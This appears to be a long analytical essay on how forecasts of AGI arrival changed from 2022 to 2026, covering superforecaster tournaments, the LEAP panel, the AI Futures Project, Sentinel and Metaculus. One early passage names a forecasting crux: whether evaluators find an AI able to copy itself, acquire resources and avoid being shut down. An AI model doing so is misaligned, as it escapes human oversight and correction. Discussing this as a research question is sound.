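The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% while their median rose, so even the direction of their change is uncertain. In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. GPT-4's release could therefore have led someone to expect AGI sooner but think catastrophe less likely, so changes in risk forecasts are a poor guide to changes in AGI dates.

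Participants later debated in the comments how much to infer from the sceptics' steady forecasts. Alex Lawsen pointed out that the institute had selected the sceptics because they confidently disagreed with the concerned group, so their failure to be persuaded is less informative than it would be for superforecasters chosen at random. Ted Sanders, one of the two experts among the sceptics, thought it was still informative, because people who start with low probabilities can find flaws in their early thinking and raise their estimates by a few points. Both points seem right, but neither is directly about dates.

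### What would have changed the sceptics' minds

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's forecast of catastrophe. Most would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

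The effect is small partly because low probabilities limit how far forecasters can expect their forecasts to rise. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a useful crux with a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic moves up to 3.37% if the event happens and down to 0.41% if it doesn't, which keeps the weighted average at 1%.

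The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The concerned group's best cruxes were more often about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong cruxes for either group. So when the sceptics barely changed their risk forecasts after GPT-4, they were behaving much as they had said they would.

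For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a change of mind among people whose reasoning the forecasters trusted would signal surprising new information. A revision by a few respected forecasters could therefore spread to others who had not examined the evidence themselves.

### Good Judgment's review of Carlsmith's premises

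In another project, which ended in May 2023, the professional superforecasters organised by the company Good Judgment reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. The project provides the closest thing to a before-and-after forecast from superforecasters in this period. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, funded it through a $231,000 contract.

Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build what he calls APS systems. These would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and be able to model how gaining power would affect their ability to reach their goals. Carlsmith gave this premise a 65% chance. Good Judgment collected superforecasters' answers in September 2022, before ChatGPT, and reopened the question in May 2023, after GPT-4.

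| | September 2022 | May 2023 | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 67.5% | 80% | +12.5 | +0.66 |

In log-odds, this is nearly as large as Samotsvety's change for AGI by late 2042.

But both the method and the group of forecasters changed between September and May. In September, 21 superforecasters worked in isolation. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where those forecasters could challenge each other, and other superforecasters added their own forecasts. The May figure is the median of everyone's last forecast.

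New members could easily have moved the median. The September answers ranged from 5% to 91.5%, with seven people at 35% or below, fourteen at 60% or above and nobody in between. Nine of the 21 were already at 80% or higher, so adding four newcomers at 80% or above would have raised the median to at least 80% without anyone revising their forecast. Discussion could also have changed people's minds without any new AI release. The change in the median is consistent with superforecasters having moved towards earlier dates after ChatGPT and GPT-4, but it doesn't show how many did.

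In May 2023 the Good Judgment panel also gave AGI a 12% chance by the start of 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 2070 figure is three times the 13% from the XPT follow-up survey a few months earlier, but the surveys used different panels, so the gap doesn't measure a revision either. The Good Judgment panel's own May 2023 forecasts for 2070 differed almost as much, at 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI.

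## Superforecasters after reasoning models: the expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The fullest record of superforecasters' views since May 2023 comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public took part in its first three rounds. Superforecasters were paid half as much as experts for each survey, but the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on it, about twice as long as the median expert.

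LEAP began in June 2025, nine months after OpenAI released o1-preview and six months after it announced o3, so it has no forecasts from before reasoning models. The background notes for its first survey gave panelists the scores of two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, on the FrontierMath test.

No other superforecaster panel fills this gap, since the XPT, its follow-up survey and the Good Judgment project had all finished by May 2023. As far as the public record shows, no group of superforecasters has answered the same AGI question before o1 and again after o3. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether, or how far, reasoning models moved superforecasters' AGI dates. The figures would look the same if superforecasters had made most of their revision in the months after GPT-4 or waited until 2026.

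### Expected impact by 2040

LEAP has repeated one broad question about the future of AI, though it isn't about AGI. In summer 2025, and again from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked panelists how large AI's net impact on society would be by the end of 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, from Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each level represents a much larger impact than the one below.

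Panelists divided 100% between levels 5 and 10. The last two columns show their average answers in 2026.

| Level | Technology of the... | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | month, year or decade | a leading brand of windscreen wipers; the VCR; credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | century | electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | millennium | agriculture, the wheel | 24% | 23% |
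| 10 | epoch | the rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The two groups started further apart but gave nearly the same answers in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared matched respondents by each person's expected level, the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person gave them.

| Mean expected level | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
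| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |

The superforecasters' forecast rose by 0.39, about twice as much as the experts', which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Moving 39 percentage points of probability up by one level, or 13 points from level 7 to level 10, in every superforecaster's forecast would produce a rise of that size. The public's forecast hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

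The level that superforecasters most often picked as likeliest also changed, from level 7 in 2025 (38% of them) to level 8 in 2026 (43%). Among experts, the share who thought level 8 likeliest rose from 38% to 53%.

About 74% of participants ended within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. The 74% includes even someone who went from 7.1 to 8.0, roughly from credit cards to electricity. The institute reported these shares for the groups combined, so we can't tell from them whether the superforecasters' rise came from many small revisions or a few large ones. If all 60 superforecasters answered both times, a dozen moving up by two levels would have been enough to produce the rise.

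This is still the clearest revision by superforecasters since ChatGPT, because the same people answered a question with the same wording. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeatedly asking a consistent panel the same questions may help distinguish real changes of view from noise. One weakness is that no event can settle this question. The institute considered it too subjective, so in the first wave it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations rather than accuracy.

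A higher impact rating also doesn't imply an earlier AGI date. A superforecaster might expect a larger impact by 2040 because businesses were adopting existing AI quickly, without changing their AGI date. Another who moved AGI from 2070 to 2050 might rate the impact by 2040 almost the same as before.

In LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, panelists distinguished sharply between what AI would be able to do and how much it would change the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives forecasts for a rapid-progress scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. Many panelists doubted that treatments discovered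 by AI would soon do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. Someone who reasons this way could bring their AGI date forward by many years and barely change their impact rating.

### The AGI dates of 2026

In LEAP's eighth survey wave, in April and May 2026, panelists also estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when that would happen if it did. AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

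Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. The median conditional date was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

Because these dates are conditional, the overall chance reaches 50% later, when the experts' conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The institute also published the years when the conditional forecast reaches 25% and 75%, so the year it reaches 62.5% can be estimated.

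| Experts: panel agrees AGI exists by | Assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The 2057 figure comes from linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065. If the superforecasters' forecast has a similar shape, their overall 50% date is around 2054.

These estimates are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers. Suppose Ann gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100, Ben 80% and Cat 40%, and that their median dates if it does arrive by then are 2035, 2050 and 2070. Ann's overall chance reaches 50% in about 2036 and Ben's in about 2057, but Cat's doesn't reach 50% this century. The middle date is therefore Ben's, 2057. If Ann and Cat swapped dates, the published medians would still be 80% and 2050, but the middle date would be Ann's, in the early 2070s.

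The experts' answers also confirm that they treat AGI and impact as separate questions. On average they gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 9 or 10 on the Richter scale by the end of 2040, but their medians imply only about a 20% chance that the panel would recognise AGI by 2039. Many of them must think AI could rival agriculture or the Industrial Revolution in importance before most of the panel would call it AGI.

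The superforecasters' earlier date is a little surprising. In the survey of November and December 2025, experts had tended to predict more progress wherever the two groups disagreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But a three-year gap between conditional medians is small, and other answers from the eighth wave are mixed. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than experts did, but they still rated AI's impact slightly lower.

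These figures are hard to compare with Good Judgment's from May 2023 because the panels and definitions were different. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070, while LEAP's gave it about 40% (half of 80%) by 2047, 23 years earlier. Reasoning models may account for much of that gap or very little. The same problem affects any comparison with the XPT's median of 2060 for advanced AI.

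The institute's summary contains two definitions of AGI. In a footnote, it describes the AGI date as the first year in which a commercial AI system does better than top human performers at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. "Top human performers" is a higher bar than the 90th percentile in the detailed conditions. But the footnote sets no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so an AI could meet either definition first. The footnote also leaves out the panel's vote. The detailed conditions are probably closer to what panelists read, since the institute presents them as the criteria for the question.

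### Forecasting what the panel will say

Strictly speaking, 2047 and 2050 are forecasts of when a majority of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The XPT's question used a similar rule, with Nick Bostrom as the only judge. Such a rule gives a definite answer to a question that people might otherwise argue about for years. But panelists might take years to agree that an AI meets a standard covering every non-physical occupation, or they might declare AGI too early. The panel will also have many different members by 2047.

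A similar question in the first wave had already caused a dispute. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. In November 2025, the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey hadn't asked for that probability.

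The mistake is easy to make, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with an example. Imagine a forecaster who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. This person gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36.

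The forecaster would answer 36% to a question about the panel's verdict while believing that rapid progress was only 23% likely. LEAP's actual question asked for a share of the panel, not a probability, and the best answer to that depends on the scoring rule. By titotal's calculation, the same forecaster should predict a share of about 35% if the institute penalises squared errors, as it does for questions of this kind, but 20% if it penalises absolute errors.

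Few panelists probably did this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question's description was three and a half pages long, and David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, admitted misreading it. Nobody can tell how many others misread it too, so the 23% has no clear meaning as a forecast of AI progress.

The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". But it defended the question's design, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a question about progress itself would be hard to score, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a panelist who will see rapid progress whatever happens can still usefully predict what everyone else will say.

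In reply, titotal argued that a single question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. Two people could both expect the panel to be split evenly, one because they think rapid progress is 50% likely and the other because they think the panel will answer at random. Asking directly for the probability of rapid progress, alongside a question that can be scored, would solve this. That seems the better design, since the extra question takes panelists little time. Karger thought the error was too small to greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report.

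Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. Even the "slow" one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while the Metaculus community's median date for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than this still had to choose "slow", and reading such an ambitious scenario may have led others to expect more.

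The AGI question of 2026 avoids some of these problems. It asks for a probability, and its answer is less sensitive to mistakes by the panel. With the error rates from titotal's example, someone who thinks AGI before 2100 is 80% likely would answer 76%, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The dates could be further off, because a panel that takes five years to agree would make every date five years later. Readers can easily miss this because the institute's heading for the result mentions only when experts expect AGI and omits the vote.

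### The reasons panelists gave, and later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute's published highlights of the eighth wave don't include the superforecasters' reasons for their AGI dates or their higher impact ratings. The rise may have been larger among superforecasters because they had underestimated AI progress more. Benjamin Todd, who sits on the panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress the most (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

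Panelists' comments in neighbouring surveys give some idea of what they were considering, although the institute did not separate the superforecasters' comments from the experts'. In late 2025, some panelists thought the high valuations of AI companies and the rapid building of data centres were signs of a bubble. Others expected better AI agents to let companies increase their revenue dramatically without hiring more people.

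By May and June 2026, panelists were also discussing Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public. The survey asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that those who expected this soon took Anthropic's decision as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. Those who expected it later argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action. Panelists who saw the decision as evidence of dangerous abilities had a reason to expect a larger impact by 2040, and perhaps earlier AGI. But the decision can't explain the whole change since the previous summer, and the comments don't show how many superforecasters found it persuasive.

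The published results of the ninth and tenth waves contain no new AGI date. Both surveys used rapid progress only as an assumption. For example, the median expert gave a 10% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was rapid, and a 2% chance if it was slow. Neither figure depends on how likely the expert thought rapid progress was.

LEAP has therefore asked its AGI question only once, in spring 2026. Any revision can't be measured cleanly until the institute asks the same question again, and it may change the wording when it does. Murphy and colleagues see being able to improve repeated questions as an advantage of a long-running panel, but each improvement would make it harder to tell whether the forecasters had changed their minds.

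## The AI Futures Project and Sentinel: forecasters who publish running updates

Two small groups with roots in Samotsvety have published a series of AGI dates from the same people before and after reasoning models, which the superforecaster panels have not. Eli Lifland, who co-founded Samotsvety, started the AI Futures Project with Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen. The project studies the future of AI full time and is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that describes AI progress month by month. Nuño Sempere, another Samotsvety co-founder, runs Sentinel, a forecasting team that watches for early signs of any kind of large-scale catastrophe.

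Lifland has a strong tournament record. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists him first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, not a tournament superforecaster. His reputation rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post about the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praised the post as almost entirely right and listed a few misses. Among the misses, Kokotajlo expected the United States to limit chip exports in mid-2024 and an AI to be able to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

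Kokotajlo and Lifland choose their own milestones, publish when their views change and usually explain why, whereas tournament panels answer other people's questions at fixed times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* notes another advantage of following individuals, which is that it avoids the problem of panel membership changing between forecasts. But with so few forecasters, other people's estimates are less able to offset one person's mistake.

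### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates up to January 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* collects the two men's median dates for AGI. The table gives the main ones.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
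| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The project now defines AGI as "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Older forecasts used more varied milestones. Lifland's 2060 date was for transformative AI. Kokotajlo's November 2023 forecast was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs, and in April 2025 he gave a date for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. The project treats these milestones as similar enough to plot on one graph, which seems reasonable for Kokotajlo's, since they all involve AI that can do nearly any intellectual job.

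He moved his median from 2029 to 2027 around the time of ChatGPT's release, but the only reason the project gives is that he joined OpenAI. As an employee, he could have learned about unreleased models, so public release dates are a poor guide to what he knew. He kept the 2027 median through GPT-4, o1 and o3.

Keeping his median at mid-2027 required some upward revision of his odds, because the years before 2025 had passed without AGI and he could no longer count whatever chance he had given them. If that chance was 15%, for example, he needed evidence that raised his log-odds by about 0.36, half of Samotsvety's revision, to stay at 50% by mid-2027.

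In February 2025, two months after OpenAI announced o3, Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast later. He credited the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. It estimates when AI will do well on a benchmark, then how long it will take to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work. He said the slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had probably also shaped his intuitions. By November he thought progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

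Lifland's forecasts changed far more. In July 2022 he cut ten years from his median because he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By January 2024 he had cut another twelve years. He had forgotten exactly why, and could only suggest that AI had progressed faster than expected, with GPT-4 as an example. In mid-2024 he moved his median earlier again, partly because he had spent time around people with earlier dates. His move to 2032 followed early results from the project's own model and higher scores than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

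At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected AGI to arrive later than they had a year before. Kokotajlo now expected it in about 4.9 years, slightly longer than the 4.5 years he had expected in December 2022. Lifland expected it in about 9 years, down from 28 in July 2022.

Several newspapers exaggerated the change in 2025 by comparing the authors' mode, 2027, with newer medians or with the output of a new model. The mode was the single year the authors thought most likely. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median well after its mode, so part of the reported delay came from switching from the mode to the median. Kokotajlo's median moved by two to three years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by about four.

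### Automated coders and automated researchers

The project's more recent forecasts focus on two milestones that come before TED-AI. One is the "automated coder," which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The company need not lay anyone off, and the engineers could still be useful.

A "superhuman AI researcher" exists when a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. It must be able to write the code for its experiments and must have what the project calls research taste, or good judgement about which ideas to test and what the results mean.

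Kokotajlo and Lifland expect these milestones to speed up later AI progress, because each lets AI do more of the work of improving AI. But they forecast automated coders and AGI separately, and moving one date earlier may not move the other by the same amount.

### From time horizons to dates

The project's forecasting model started from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A forecaster chose the time horizon an automated coder would need and estimated how quickly horizons were doubling. The model converted the chosen horizon into "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. It then projected how fast effective compute would grow, including any speedup from AI's contribution to research. Repeating the calculation thousands of times with different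 plausible inputs gave a distribution of dates.

The authors then adjust the model's results using their own judgement. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automated coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his forecast for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Forecasters can change their dates because they revised their model, even without any news about AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Lifland had already moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the older model. An outside critic had found several mistakes in it, and the authors paid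 the critic a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

### The updates of April and August 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. The forecasters had added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4. Opus 4.6 had also impressed him enough to lower the 80%-success time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

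A simplified calculation shows which of his two changes mattered more. It assumes that AI can now do one-hour tasks and that a year has 2,000 working hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from one hour | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 12.6 | 5.5 months | 69 months |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 4 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 11.0 | 4 months | 44 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the wait by 19 months, while cutting the target by two thirds shortens it by only 6. The actual forecasting model gives shorter waits because it allows the doublings to speed up. Still, the estimated growth rate probably did more to move Kokotajlo's date than his impression of one AI model.

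In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) moved their dates only slightly earlier but changed their preferred method. It now uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they project the growth of uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, which must therefore grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

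The present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested about 4, while a METR study had measured between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030. With an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors derived from the surveys, it gives spring 2027.

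Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizon, coding uplift and AI companies' revenue, all gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he supplied the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they had tried not to look at the results first.

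A reader who commented on the August update pointed out that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. That put it before spring 2029, at least 22 months earlier than his January median. A little of the change may come from a clarification of the question. From August, the forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Previously, some of the forecasters had assumed this and others had not thought much about it.

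### The update of 10 November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In a new update, Lifland and colleagues reported that by 10 November they all thought one would likely arrive in 2027, provided there was no substantial deliberate slowdown. On the same assumption, they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

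Kokotajlo's two estimates are unusually easy to compare because he dated the same milestone both times, less than three months apart, and in each case assumed that nobody deliberately slowed progress. His median moved at least a year earlier, and the time he expected to remain before the milestone fell by about half or more.

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an 11-week investigation using internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic combines many tests into one capability index. METR estimated that scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), at about 29 points a year instead of 15. One researcher told METR that coding and running an experiment used to take a day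 or two, and that with AI's help he was willing to try more ideas.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This gives the November update's estimate that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In *AI 2027*, progress reached that speed in about April 2027, five months after the update. The project's own model had forecast a still slower acceleration. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, it had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that speed by November 2026.

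Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's runs that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI automates | late 2027 |
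| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the hardest to trust because it comes from the small fraction of simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just failed to predict that estimate. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later. They had several hypotheses about what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

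They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine the main conclusions. People outside METR and Anthropic can also see little of the evidence behind their central input. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to 凤凰网, the project noted that a public graph supports the 1.9 estimate, but that far less public evidence supports the 80% share and hence the figure of 1.7. METR's alternative assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the increase in each case, AI alone would make progress about 1.1 to 2.5 times as fast.

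The assumption of no slowdown also matters, especially because the authors urged the industry to pause. Suppose a forecaster thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent this. The forecaster's overall probability is then 45%, which is too low to call the arrival likely.

### Sentinel's revision

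Sentinel publishes a weekly newsletter on events that might precede a global catastrophe. Language models first filter millions of news items, and the forecasting team then assigns probabilities to some of the consequences. AI is one of the newsletter's many subjects, so the team has less reason than the AI Futures Project to build a detailed model of AI progress.

In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Counting from that month to the middle of each year, the remaining wait fell from about 4.6 years to 1.6. The article is about AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop, the same development that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast.

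"Superhuman AI" could mean a system that surpasses people at AI research or one that surpasses them at almost everything, and the AI Futures Project forecasts the two separately. Sentinel's date for "superhuman AI" therefore can't be matched to either milestone by the term alone. The two groups' revisions also aren't fully independent evidence, because their founders worked together at Samotsvety and both groups revised their dates in a month when METR's report led many forecasters to reconsider theirs.

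### Objections to the forecasts

Time horizons come from test tasks, which are tidier than most real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could manage at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if it stayed constant and each doubling took four months, AI would reach a given horizon in real work about 20 months after reaching it on the tests. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would make the delay longer.

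Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had already conceded in August that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up. The authors kept it as one of three methods because time horizons are easier to measure than uplift. Their November dates depend much less on it, so Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to the forecasts of early 2026 than to the latest ones.

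Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepted that METR had found evidence of AI automating AI research but disputed its implications. People who expect AGI late often argue that AI will struggle to get enough data from fields outside AI research, an argument METR's report doesn't address. This objection applies more to the TED-AI forecast than to the one for a superhuman AI researcher. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. METR had found that faster growth in computing power for training explained little of it, but computing power for experiments is a separate resource. If it contributed a lot, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 80%.

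Some people who broadly share the project's outlook also thought its revision went too far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

An older objection is that people who study AI risk tend to be those who already expected AGI soon. Lifland discounted his colleagues' early dates for this reason in 2021, and AI's results on MATH and MMLU were the first evidence to move him substantially. Kokotajlo already had a median of 2029 that year. The forecasters emphasise that they update in both directions, and their later dates in 2025 support this, but a group can do so and still be too early throughout. The two men also influence each other. Kokotajlo moved later in 2025 because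 of Lifland's argument, and in August 2026 he lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for coding uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

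## The Metaculus community and AI researchers: who moved faster

The AI Futures Project and Sentinel depend on the judgement of a few people. Metaculus and the surveys of AI researchers each combine hundreds or thousands of answers, and they show how far AGI dates moved outside the elite groups. Metaculus also records its median continuously, so readers can compare the day before a release with the day after, whereas a survey can't show any change until its next round.

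### The weak and strong AGI questions

Metaculus has two main AGI questions, and both require one unified system that can explain its own actions. The easier one is about "weak" AGI, which The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes as AI that can do the tasks a typical college graduate finds easy. For example, it must solve the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and without explicit training, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

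The harder question is about "strong" AGI. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, which reproduces the criteria, the system must:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include text, images and audio;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, once it has suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, the general knowledge test;
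- solve interview-level programming problems.

The Turing test and the model car task each require only one good demonstration. The question is when someone will publicly announce such a system. Chris_Leong (2023) pointed out in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the system could exist some time before the announcement.

The XPT's question about advanced AI used nearly the same criteria, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The car is probably harder than the game because it needs robotics, so this difference can't explain why the superforecasters' median was 20 years later than Metaculus's when the tournament closed.

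### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

In the year to spring 2023, the median date for strong AGI moved more than 25 years earlier. The Decoder wrote that recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the reason, and mentioned Microsoft researchers who had seen a glimpse of AGI in GPT-4. The medians from 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, can be used to check whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused the fall.

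| | Strong AGI | Remaining wait | Weak AGI | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | mid-2057 | 35.2 years | October 2042 | 20.5 years |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17.7 years | 2028 | 5.7 years |
| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | 8.5 years | January 2026 | 2.8 years |

These waits count spring as mid-April and a year without a month as the middle of that year.

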